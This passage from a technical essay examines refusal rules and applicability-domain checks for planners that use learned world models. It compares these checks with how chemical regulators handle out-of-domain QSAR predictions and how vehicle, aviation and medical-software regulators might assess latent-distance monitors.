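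In the other example, the next state has two parts, and only one affects the reward. The model predicts that part perfectly and always gets the other part wrong. Its error is as large as possible by the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, so a check on prediction accuracy would refuse every plan from this model, even though the model gives every policy the correct value.

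They also prove that watching a robot fail may not show whether the model or the planner is to blame. Suppose a robot can pull, push or lift a block, but its planner only ever considers pulling and pushing. The model predicts that all three will fail, and the planner breaks the tie by pulling, which does fail. There are two possible explanations:

- Pushing would have worked. The model is at fault, because a correct model would have led this planner to push.
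- Only lifting would have worked. The planner is at fault, because it never considers lifting and a correct model would not have helped.

The robot pulls and fails in both cases, so recordings of its normal operation would be identical however long they ran. Guessing the cause from them would be no better than chance. The model also predicts the result of pulling correctly, so an alarm that compares predictions with observations would not go off. Trying a push would reveal the cause. In 400 simulated pairs of this kind, targeted trials raised the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 100%.

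### Results for Dual-Frontier

The controlled tests used artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the researchers could compute every true outcome. Over 11,520 requests, accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage led to harmful choices in 5.1% of cases. Dual-Frontier reduced this to 0.3%. When there was little evidence, the strict version of the rule sometimes refused everything.

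The number of trials needed to tell two plans apart grows with the inverse square of the true difference between them, so halving the difference quadruples the trials. But one thorough test of the whole model can serve many later decisions. For 200 comparisons, a shared test took 664 trials, while testing each comparison separately took 350,400.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on language models that call software functions. An agent proposed a call, a separate world model suggested a revision and predicted its consequences, and the rule determined which call to use. They report that the rule raised the success rate of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B from 63% to 92%, averaged over three benchmarks, while accepting every revision lowered it to 51%.

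These figures are inconsistent. On the BFCL benchmark, the revisions were right for 22.5% of requests. Dual-Frontier accepted revisions for 55.6% of requests and kept the agent's own call for the other 44.4%. Even if every call it kept had been right, total success could not exceed $22.5 + 44.4 = 66.9\%$, but the reported rate is 78.1%. The results for the other agent, based on Qwen3-8B, have the same problem. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the results from the artificial worlds are better evidence.

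The guarantee for the calibrated version is also weaker than it may seem, because it limits accepted plans that bring no improvement as a share of all requests, not of accepted plans. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts a tenth of requests, up to half of the accepted plans could be no better than the reference.

### A case where the two kinds of check disagree

Suppose a robot arm can free a block with a slow pull, a tilted pull or a push from behind. In similar scenes, these make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the recordings. The domain check refuses any action with a share below 10%. The certificate follows CURE's formula for a single scene, with a model error of 0.05 and no tolerance. For both blocks, the certificate is lowest when it compares the planner's choice with the slow pull:

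| | Loose block | Tight block |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, slow pull | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Predicted success, tilted pull | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Predicted success, push from behind | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Planner's choice | tilted pull | push |
| Domain check | accepts | refuses |
| Predicted gain over the slow pull | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Model error × difference in support | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Certificate | −0.06 | 0.27 |
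| Decision by certificate | refuses | accepts |

For the loose block, both pulls have plenty of support, but they are so nearly tied that a small error could reverse their order. Choosing the wrong one would make little difference, and a tolerance of 0.1 would allow the choice. For the tight block, the push has little support, but its lead is more than twice what the model's errors could account for. The domain check would reject the push, which is the best action, and leave the robot with one that fails more often than not.

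The certificate compares actions with each other and sets no minimum for success. If the predicted chances of success were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.40, it would accept the push, although the tower would probably fall. An engineer who wants the robot to stop in such a case has to include stopping among the actions and give it a value.

### Correct predictions, failed plans

Both certificates also depend on a score that measures what the robot is supposed to achieve. Planners with short rollouts often use closeness to a goal image instead, and in a study of planning limits, Alrasheed and colleagues show how this can fail. They used 16 simulated manipulation tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps. At points along an expert's run, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives and counted a target as within range if the model ranked the expert's actions in the top tenth.

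With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. A predictor 81 times as large made more accurate predictions but did not extend the range. Rollouts that continued to the target extended it to at least twenty steps.

Comparing the learned model with the perfect simulator shows how much of the failure is due to prediction error. With the target twenty steps away, the simulator's success rate was 41% and the learned model's was 40%, so perfect predictions would hardly have helped. At five steps, the rates were 92% and 76%. Part of that 16-point gap may come from how the planners scored plans, because the simulator's planner used the true positions of the hand and objects while the learned model's planner compared latent states.

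The failures come from judging a plan by how close it gets to the goal in five steps. A gripper may first have to move away from a block to get around it, and that detour scores badly. If the goal is far off, good and bad plans also end at similar distances from it. Checks on the predictions can't detect this problem, and a certificate based on the same score would only confirm that the plan gets closest to the goal within five steps. Zhu and colleagues also note that a rollout that stops early needs a separate bound on the error of its final score.

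Success rose from 30% to 47% with a thirty-step rollout and the same amount of computation, and to 76% with five-step rollouts and subgoals taken from an expert's run five steps ahead. An engineer could also treat the distance to the target as part of the applicability domain, measure the planner's range in advance, and have the robot request a nearer subgoal whenever the target is beyond that range.

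### What the certificates require

CURE needs a known set of actions and an estimate of each action's share of the recordings. Kim and colleagues' planner chose a single action for the whole video, but for a sequence of actions, the shares multiply. If every action in a ten-step plan has a share of 50%, the whole sequence has a share of about 0.1%, and the support factor is at least 32. A model error of 0.03 would then cancel almost any advantage on a scale from 0 to 1.

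Both methods need held-out cases with measured outcomes, which are scarcest for the actions that matter most. Among 200 held-out recordings, an action with a 5% share appears about ten times and one with a 0.5% share about once. Zhu and colleagues state that their bound no longer applies if a plan uses an action absent from the held-out data. Kim and colleagues set a maximum support weight $M$ and treat actions whose weight exceeds it as unsupported, so the certificate includes a domain check on actions. With $K$ actions to choose from, each needs a share of at least $1/(KM)$ to count as supported, or 0.5% for 20 actions and $M = 10$.

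It has no such check on scenes. The behaviour policy is itself a learned estimate and returns a share for every action, even in a scene unlike any in the recordings. If the encoder gives a new maze the code of an old one, the predicted gain, the model error and the support weights all apply to the old maze, and the certificate may pass by a wide margin. An engineer therefore still needs to check the current camera image separately, preferably by comparing it with the decoded image, before relying on a certificate to choose among the actions.

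## How chemical regulators treat predictions outside the domain

Chemical regulators first check whether the model's domain covers the substance, then whether the prediction is good enough for the decision at hand. An out-of-domain result usually leads to more work on the prediction, and regulators still accept many of these predictions.

### The OECD's checklists

Experience with QSARs taught regulators that a valid model can still give predictions they shouldn't accept. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, which more than 40 experts helped to write, therefore has one checklist for the model and another for each prediction. The model checklist follows the five principles from 2004. The prediction checklist has four principles of its own:

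1. The input is correct, so the structure that the user entered really represents the substance.
2. The substance is within the model's applicability domain.
3. The prediction is reliable.
4. The outcome is fit for the regulatory purpose.

The fourth principle has something in common with CURE's certificate. Suppose a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty. The assessor can't use that prediction to apply the rule, because the error could easily be larger than the 0.01 margin.

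The framework lets the model's developer choose how to define the domain. The assessor only checks that the definition is detailed enough to place a substance inside or outside it. *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023), by an officer of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), gives examples of how to grade the uncertainty. It is low if the software reports that the substance is fully inside the domain and explains why, medium if the software gives no clear explanation, and high if some fragments of the molecule are unknown to the model.

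A prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain "should not be considered further". The framework allows exceptions with a valid justification, for example if a laboratory test is technically impossible but the assessor still needs a number. If a substance lies near the border, or the developer's definition doesn't settle whether it is inside, the decision depends on the third principle.

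To judge reliability, the assessor tries to reproduce the prediction, checks the model's overall accuracy, and compares the substance with the range of the training data. The assessor also considers whether known mechanisms and other evidence support the result, and how well the model predicts similar substances. Gissi's example of the last check is an amine with an eight-carbon chain. If the model does well on related amines with six to ten carbons, the uncertainty is low. If the only data are for amines with three to six carbons, the uncertainty is medium, even if the model predicts all of them well. If the model misclassifies one of the closely related amines, the uncertainty is high.

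This check can support a prediction for a substance that is formally outside the domain. The substance may be outside only because nobody had data on its relatives when the developer built the model. If newer data show that the model predicts those relatives well, that counts in the prediction's favour under the framework. The OECD adds that a thorough assessment of one prediction may be more informative than the model's general domain.

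The assessor grades the uncertainty of each checklist item, which is high by default if the prediction fails that item. The framework suggests accepting predictions whose overall uncertainty is low or medium, but each authority can set its own weights and requirements.

A third checklist covers results that combine several predictions. Agreement between models reduces uncertainty only if the models are independent and have different weaknesses, which is also the condition for trusting an ensemble. The second edition of the framework, which the OECD published in 2024, adds a standard format for reporting these combined results.

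### The incentive to draw a narrow domain

According to the framework, developers should measure a model's performance within the domain they have defined, and a narrower domain generally gives better performance. A developer can therefore improve the published figures by narrowing the domain, without improving the model. In the 2012 comparison by Sahigara and colleagues, for instance, the kernel density check gave the best scores because it excluded the most compounds. Reporting only those scores would make the model look much better.

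The framework's main text lists several things to look at when judging performance, including the size of the data sets and the choice of statistics, but not the share of chemicals that the domain excludes. An assessor also needs that share to compare two models fairly, just as an engineer needs the answer rate to compare two refusal rules.

Developers probably also face some pressure to keep the domain wide. A company can't use a model that excludes the substance it needs a prediction for, so a developer who draws the domain too narrowly will lose users.

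### REACH

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register their substances and supply safety data, much of it from laboratory tests. Annex XI of the law (reachonline.eu, *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*) allows a QSAR result instead of a test if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's domain, the result is adequate for classification or risk assessment, and the documentation is adequate.

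The EU's rules on biocides, which ECHA quotes in its guidance, set the same four conditions and add that a QSAR may indicate that a hazard is present, but not that it is absent. The cost rule for thresholds supports this restriction if a missed hazard does more harm than an unnecessary test.

REACH makes falling within the model's domain a legal condition for using a prediction, but ECHA applies it with some flexibility. In *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation* (2024), a set of answers to questions from companies, ECHA says it won't reject a prediction just because the substance is slightly outside the range of one descriptor, as long as the training set contains good analogues that the model predicts well and nothing else is wrong. If ECHA finds other problems, it may list the domain among them.

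If the company's argument fails, the company has to fill the data gap another way, usually with a test. The companies that registered furfuryl alcohol used ECOSAR, a US Environmental Protection Agency program, to predict its toxicity to water fleas, algae and fish. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2024) rejected all three predictions because the model's training set had fewer than five chemicals, and ECHA requires at least five for every descriptor.

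The rejection concerned the model's validity, not its domain, but a domain check on such a small model would mean little anyway. In the earlier leverage example, with training points at 1, 2, 8 and 9, a new chemical with a value as high as 12.9 would still pass.

ECHA also rejected the old laboratory studies that the companies had submitted. The fish test, for instance, had lasted 48 hours instead of 96. In January 2024 the agency ordered new tests, due by October 2027, more than eleven years after the companies submitted the dossier.

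ECHA's practical guide *How to use and report (Q)SARs* (August 2025 edition) advises companies that their dossiers should explicitly address the conditions for using QSARs.

### Mutagenic impurities in medicines

The best figures on out-of-domain results come from the pharmaceutical industry. Drugs can contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacture, some of which might damage DNA. ICH M7, an international guideline that drug regulators follow, lets companies screen these impurities with QSARs if there are no adequate data from the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria.

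The guideline calls for two models. One is rule-based and looks for structural alerts, which are parts of a molecule that experts associate with DNA damage. The other is statistical and is trained on test results. If neither model flags the impurity, it goes into class 5 and needs no special control. An impurity with an unexplained alert goes into class 3, and the company must either test it or keep it below a strict limit.

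Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, report that 18% of the impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had an out-of-domain result. Companies followed up such inconclusive results with expert knowledge for 70% of the impurities and with another model for 6%. They tested or controlled 21% and did nothing further about the remaining 3%.

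To find out how risky these results are, the researchers collected predictions and Ames results for 15,886 chemicals from company archives. At least one model was out of domain for about 25% of them. The table shows how often the chemicals turned out to be mutagens:

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
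| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| Out of domain | Indeterminate | 78 | 28.2% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |

Overall, about 14% of the chemicals with an out-of-domain result were mutagens, compared with about 18% of the others, so being outside the domain was not in itself a sign of danger. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of the out-of-domain chemicals are new drug molecules without reactive parts. This pattern might not hold for a planner, because its search favours plans that the model overrates.

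The difference between the first two rows is also small. If companies tested every chemical in the second and third rows, they would find one mutagen per 8.5 tests, compared with one per 12 for chemicals that both models cleared. Some of the 8.1% may be noise, since the Ames test doesn't always give the same result twice.

Some statistical models calculate a probability of mutagenicity even for chemicals outside their domain, and that probability can still be useful. When it was below 0.2 and the rule-based model was negative, 8.8% of the chemicals were mutagens, almost the same as when both models were clearly negative. When it was between 0.2 and 0.4, the figure was 17.1%. A rule that discarded every out-of-domain prediction would lose this distinction.

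These rates come from several companies and several models, and the researchers had to convert the models' outputs to a common scale. Companies also tend to test impurities that already look suspicious, so the rates among untested impurities may differ.

### What expert review changes

The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed predictions for 519 impurities between May 2016 and April 2017. According to Amberg and colleagues, the experts agreed with the models' combined result 87% of the time. They changed 4.2% of the positive results to negative and 2.1% of the negative results to positive. They mainly affected indeterminate results, where the evidence conflicts. They judged 61% of those negative and 11% positive, and left 28% undecided.

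The Committee on Mutagenicity advises on chemical safety in the UK. Its *Guidance on the use of (Q)SAR models to predict genotoxicity* (2026) cites a 2021 study led by P. Suresh Jayasekara and says that expert review can overturn 75% of out-of-domain calls. "Overturn" is slightly misleading, because an out-of-domain call is neither positive nor negative. It seems to mean that the experts reached a conclusion where the model had not, which doesn't imply that they found 75% of the chemicals harmless.

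The committee's guidance, published in February 2026, treats QSARs as a preliminary step before laboratory testing and recommends a thorough expert review whenever a chemical is outside the domain. The reviewer may run another model, but the committee still wants an expert to look at the result, because two models can make the same mistake.

It also summarises the current questions and answers on ICH M7. If an impurity is outside the domain of one of the two models, the company needs an additional assessment before it can put the impurity in class 5. This can be a comparison with similar chemicals that have Ames results, an expert's judgement of whether the structure could react with DNA, or another model of the same kind that covers the impurity. The ICH document states that a mutagenic structure is unlikely to produce an out-of-domain result, because chemists understand well which structures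 react with DNA. The 11.8% in the table suggests that this slightly understates the risk, though the risk is not much lower when both models give clear negatives.

### One impurity from prediction to decision

Cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine oxide is an impurity that forms during the manufacture of a drug. Amberg and colleagues describe how it passed through the process:

1. The rule-based model covered the molecule and found no alert.
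2. The statistical model predicted that it was not mutagenic, but flagged it as out of domain because of the part of the molecule that contains phosphorus.
3. Reviewers looked for tested chemicals with the same part and found triphenylphosphine and triphenylphosphine oxide. The second differs from the impurity only in having a third flat ring of carbon atoms where the impurity has a ring saturated with hydrogen.
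4. Both had been negative in the Ames test.
5. The reviewers concluded that the impurity was not mutagenic and put it in class 5.

The two analogues filled the specific gap that the domain check had found. The argument applies only to mutagenicity, not to other effects such as toxicity to fish.

Another impurity in the same paper had similar initial results but ended in class 3. The rule-based model gave no alert, though its output listed a feature that the impurity shared with a known mutagen, and the impurity was outside the statistical model's domain. A second statistical model gave an inconclusive result but highlighted an oxime group, in which a carbon atom is double-bonded to a nitrogen atom that carries a hydroxyl group. The most similar chemicals with this group were mutagens, and so were two more that the reviewers found in other databases.

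The statistical model's domain check gave the same result for both impurities. The decisions differed because of the test results for each impurity's neighbours, which a distance to those neighbours doesn't measure.

### Published models without a domain

Many researchers don't define a domain at all. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (Evangelista and Papa, 2025) examined 86 models from 2010 to 2024 that predict whether chemicals interfere with thyroid hormones. It found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37%, and called this "alarming". Leverage was the most common method for defining the domain in the rest.

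The developers had mostly followed the OECD's principle on measuring performance, and had checked 83 of the 86 models on chemicals outside the training set. Carelessness about testing therefore can't fully explain why many of them skipped the principle on applicability domains.

Thirteen of the 32 cases are less serious than the rest. Four models covered only polychlorinated biphenyls or their close derivatives, so a user could guess where they apply. For the other nine, the developers compared the training data with collections of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs after building the models. The review contains no similar explanation for the remaining 19. The newest work looks better, since all four papers with new models that Evangelista and Papa describe from the first seven months of 2025, including one of their own, define a domain.

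### Why an in-or-out answer is not enough

A company that used a model without a domain would have trouble under REACH, but a domain check alone doesn't satisfy ECHA either. The Danish QSAR Database lists whether each prediction is inside the domain, but not why. ECHA usually doesn't accept these predictions because its assessors can't check that they are inside the domain. It treats the separate Danish QSAR Models differently because they give assessors enough detail to evaluate a prediction.

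ECHA has no plans to standardise how developers define a domain, and asks companies not to focus on the formula for similarity. Its assessors look at whether the analogues make sense for the property being predicted. They apply the same standard to neural networks, and have accepted some predictions from them. The agency sees no point in publishing its assessments of models, because a model may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Some companies used to assume that if ECHA accepted a model, it would accept all the model's predictions.

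These regulators are persuaded by a documented argument about one prediction for one purpose. A distance can be part of that argument, but the refusal rules described earlier mostly produce only a distance and a decision to accept or refuse the plan. A planner could come closer to such an argument by retrieving the most similar recorded transitions for each plan, preferably ones not used in training, and reporting how well the model predicted them. An engineer could then examine the evidence behind each decision.

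The planner would still have no reviewer to decide which similarities matter. Chemists have begun to automate some of that work, and the Committee on Mutagenicity reports that review tools inside QSAR software have matched the conclusions expected of a human expert. Those tools can draw on decades of knowledge about which structures react with DNA, but nobody has a comparable list of the features that make a latent state dangerous.

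## Whether regulators of vehicles, aircraft and medical software would accept such rules

Regulators who approve automated vehicles and aircraft also want to know where a system works, but they mostly expect a list of real-world conditions, such as rain, light and type of road, which engineers call an operational design domain. No regulator or standards body appears to have publicly accepted or rejected a distance, density or leverage check for a planner, so their existing requirements are the best guide to how they would treat one.

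### Conditions that a person can check

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out how to write an operational design domain. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), the environment (such as weather and light) and moving elements (such as traffic). The developer has to provide an objective measurement for each condition. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, for instance, the domain should specify rainfall of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can also depend on each other. In one example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

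The vehicle already applies a refusal rule by comparing current driving conditions with this domain. If it is about to leave the domain, it can switch to a more limited mode, ask a person to take over, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop.

An applicability domain depends on the data the model learned from, and a situation can fall inside it but outside the operational design domain, or the reverse. Suppose a shuttle may drive in daylight, on marked roads, in dry weather or light rain. A carnival parade with people on stilts could meet all these conditions but fall outside the applicability domain, because the training data contain nothing like it. Rain of 3 millimetres an hour is outside the operational design domain, but it may fall inside the applicability domain if the camera images look just like those from permitted rain. Anyone can check the rainfall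 with a gauge, but nobody can tell by looking at a street how far its latent state lies from the nearest recordings.

A domain check could help in cases like the parade, because ISO acknowledges that in practice no operational design domain covers everything that can happen where a vehicle drives. A developer could try to close the gap by adding latent distance to the domain's list of conditions, since ISO 34503 allows new attributes that can be measured objectively. But a latent distance describes how the surroundings relate to one particular model, and the standard calls for a domain that drivers and dispatchers can understand. Using the distance as an additional monitor seems more natural. The standard doesn't cover monitoring requirements, so it neither rules this out nor supports it.

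### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for an applicability domain. Its guidance on trustworthy AI introduces "learning assurance", evidence that the data and the training process have produced a suitable model. According to *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), a critical part of learning assurance is defining the operational design domain (ODD) rigorously and verifying it.

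Testing a system across its whole applicability domain is hard, even when the domain is defined by conditions a person can check. If there are seven conditions with five levels each, they form 78,125 combinations, and test flights will cover only a small share of them.

Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, list two demands from certification guidance, using a vision system that supports landing as their example. The operator must monitor the environmental conditions during operation, and someone must check whether those conditions match the training distribution. A nearest-neighbour or density check is one way to meet the second demand.

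*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an operational design domain for its learned component. For a landing camera, the aircraft's domain might require daylight and five kilometres of visibility, and the component's domain could then limit the brightness, contrast and blur of the image. Engineers can measure these three properties and explain them to a pilot, and a distance check on them would avoid most of the geometric problems of a large latent space.

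The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It does not yet cover the most autonomous systems, so it would not apply to a planner that flew an aircraft without supervision.

EASA has also begun to write rules for AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency opened a three-month consultation on the proposal in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA describes the first as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

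### Road vehicles

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved rules that require automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations gave these countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

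The other version is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and can decline if it gives reasons.

The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that it has identified and reduced the hazards and tested the system enough for its intended scope.

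Industry standards take a similar approach. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends established vehicle safety methods to AI components. A manufacturer could include a latent distance check in its safety case, much as a chemist can choose how to define a QSAR's domain, but it would have to show that the check works.

Some governments doubt that the new rules suit systems in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether such systems need separate requirements. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's paper raises concerns that people can see little of how the model makes decisions and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. A latent distance would do little to ease these concerns, because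 investigators could not identify a cause from that number alone.

### One EU requirement, line by line

The EU already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) specifies what a vehicle must do at the boundaries of its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. The table uses the original text.

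Suppose a manufacturer applies for approval of a shuttle whose planner uses a learned world model. The only boundary check measures the average distance from a latent state to its five nearest neighbours among the recorded driving scenes. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the shuttle stops.

| Requirement | Evidence the manufacturer could file | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the domain's conditions and boundaries (3.1) | Distances for scenes recorded inside and outside the domain | A link between a large distance and a particular condition |
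| Determine whether the conditions for activation are met (3.1.1) | The distance for the camera images before departure | Proof that the place and time are permitted, since a forbidden street can look like a permitted one |
| Detect and respond when a condition no longer holds (3.1.2) | The share of test drives in heavy rain, fog or darkness that exceed the threshold | A limit on missed exits, because conformal calibration on familiar drives limits only false refusals |
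| Anticipate exits from the domain (3.1.3) | Distances for the imagined states in rollouts | Warning of changes that the model cannot predict, such as fog around the next bend |
| Conditions and boundaries set by the manufacturer (3.1.4) | The threshold, the encoder and the recordings | Boundaries for rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and, where relevant, area |
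| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary and warn any operator (3.1.5) | Logs showing that each refusal triggers the manoeuvre and the warning | Evidence that the manoeuvre is safe in an unfamiliar scene |

The check would not be enough for compliance on its own. Ordinary instruments do better for most of the listed conditions. A clock gives the time of day, a satellite receiver shows whether the vehicle is in the permitted area, and sensors can measure rain and light. A latent distance combines changes in all these conditions with harmless differences, such as a newly painted house.

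Testing could fill some of the gaps in the table. To be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than 5% of exits into heavy rain, the manufacturer needs 59 independent test drives into heavy rain without a miss, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. Meeting the same standard for all five of the seven listed conditions other than time and area would take 295 drives. Testing combinations of conditions, such as fog at dusk, would take more.

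The requirement to anticipate exits is even harder to meet. The regulation aims for braking of at most $a = 4$ metres per second squared during a minimal risk manoeuvre. From speed $v$, the time and distance to a full stop are

$$t = \frac{v}{a}, \qquad s = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 70 km/h, this takes 4.9 seconds and 47 metres, so a rollout would have to predict the exit at least five seconds ahead. By then the model may have replaced the unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, as happened with Seo and colleagues' simulated car, and the distance from the training data would stay low.

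The check would fit better in the manufacturer's evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation also requires and which must cover risk from missed detections. The application form has entries for the design provisions that keep the vehicle safe when conditions exceed the domain, for the choice of test scenarios, and for the results and their uncertainty. The manufacturer could use ordinary sensors for the listed conditions and file the latent check as a further defence against scenes that nobody listed, such as the parade. The most useful evidence would be the error rate at each answer rate, measured on plans that the planner itself had selected. An authority might well accept the check in this role, because the vehicle would not depend on it to recognise rain or darkness.

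### Medical software and the AI Act

Medical regulators begin with the decision a model will support. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that inform decisions about drugs. The agency asks developers to define the question, then the model's exact role in answering it, and then the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, uses the same two factors and also covers how relevant the validation tests are to the intended use.

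Neither document was written for planners, but their reasoning applies to them too. Suppose a model predicts blood sugar and a planner uses it to choose insulin doses. If the training data come only from adults, a distance check might flag a child's readings as unfamiliar. A threshold strict enough when a nurse reviews every dose could be too loose for a pump that acts alone, as the cost rule also implies. A reviewer would still want test results from children, because a child whose readings resemble an adult's may respond differently to insulin.

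The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. People must also be able to oversee them, which includes understanding their limits and stopping them. A refusal rule that hands control to a person could help with oversight, but only if that person can tell what is wrong, for instance by looking at the most similar recorded cases.

When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The duties apply to aircraft and road vehicles only through each sector's own rules.

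### Precedents for domain checks in controllers

No regulator or standards body is publicly known to have accepted, rejected or even named a distance, density or leverage check for a planner or controller. Approval files are rarely public, so an authority may have considered such a check without outsiders knowing.

The nearest precedent is probably EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean. It covers how to detect unfamiliar inputs and monitor a neural network in operation, and its main example is a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. That system does not plan, so no search selects its inputs. Approving a monitor for it would therefore not show that the same monitor is good enough for a planner.

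Vehicle regulators discuss numerical warning signs that are imperfect. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on measures that could help monitor automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, in a set of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832.

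The distance to the vehicle ahead has an obvious physical meaning and has been compared with real crashes. A developer who wants a regulator to take a distance in a model's latent space seriously will probably need comparable evidence from real outcomes.

### Seconds instead of years

A chemical regulator can ask for a test and wait years for the result, as happened with furfuryl alcohol. But a vehicle at 70 km/h travels almost two metres in a tenth of a second, which leaves no time to collect the missing evidence.

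Stopping also requires a prediction. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. A planner that has just refused its plans can hardly rely on the same world model to find that place, so the manufacturer needs a separate fallback, such as a simple controller that uses distance sensors to brake within the lane.

Unlike a chemist, a vehicle can refuse just part of a plan. ISO 34503 allows a more limited mode near the boundary. Slowing from 70 to 35 km/h cuts the braking distance from 47 to 12 metres and gives the cameras more time to see clearly. A planner could therefore use a cautious threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping, which would reduce the harm from false refusals.

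Restarting after a stop is another problem, because the EU regulation lets the vehicle move off only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An operator can see when heavy rain ends. But a banner across the road that raises the latent distance will keep it high for as long as the banner hangs there, even if the vehicle could pass safely underneath. The operator won't know what to look for unless the system can show which part of the image is unfamiliar.

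UN negotiators have not settled all of these questions either. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on what should happen after such a stop, including whether to switch off the driving feature and what to record when a vehicle leaves its domain.

### What retraining does to an approved domain

A limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour means the same thing after a software update, although the manufacturer has to retest whether the vehicle drives safely up to that limit. Retraining the encoder, however, can make a threshold on latent distance meaningless.

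Suppose an authority has approved a threshold of 1.0. A familiar street has a distance of 0.8 and an unfamiliar one has a distance of 1.6. If retraining doubles every latent coordinate, the familiar street moves to 1.6 and the vehicle refuses to drive there. If retraining halves them, the unfamiliar street drops to 0.8 and passes. The world model's predictions could be equally good in all three versions, because the predictor can adapt to the new scale.

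Leverage avoids this particular problem if the engineer recomputes it. Let the rows of $Z$ be the training latent states, and suppose retraining multiplies every latent state $z$ by an invertible matrix $A$. Then

$$(Az)^{\top}\left(A Z^{\top}Z A^{\top}\right)^{-1}Az = z^{\top}(Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}z,$$

so stretching or rotating the latent space changes nothing. But retraining a neural network usually changes the space in more complicated ways. It can give two scenes the same code that used to have different ones, and then no recalculation can separate them.

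A manufacturer should keep the original camera recordings as well as their latent states, because retraining the model changes how it encodes the recordings. After retraining, the manufacturer can encode the recordings again, recalibrate the threshold and compare the old and new decisions scene by scene. Comparing only the overall refusal rates could miss important changes. If both versions refuse 500 of 10,000 test scenes, the rate is 5% each time, even if they refuse entirely different scenes. The manufacturer should look most closely at the scenes that the old version refused and the new one accepts.

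Under the EU regulation, software that matters for approval has an identification number, and the vehicle must record which version was running at each logged event. An investigator can therefore find out which encoder and threshold were in use when a vehicle failed to stop.

Regulators are also looking for ways to avoid a new approval after every update. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for later changes, and the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for vehicles. Under this proposal, authorities would examine how a company handles its data, tests its models and controls changes, and would not have to approve each updated model again.

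This would suit domain checks well, because an authority could approve the procedure for setting a threshold instead of the threshold itself. The plan could require fresh calibration, a repeat of the tests in rain and fog, and a limit on how many previously refused scenes the new version may accept without review. But the authority would depend on the company's own tests. If a retrained encoder encoded parades the same way as ordinary traffic, and the test recordings contained no parade, neither the company nor the authority would notice before the vehicle met one.
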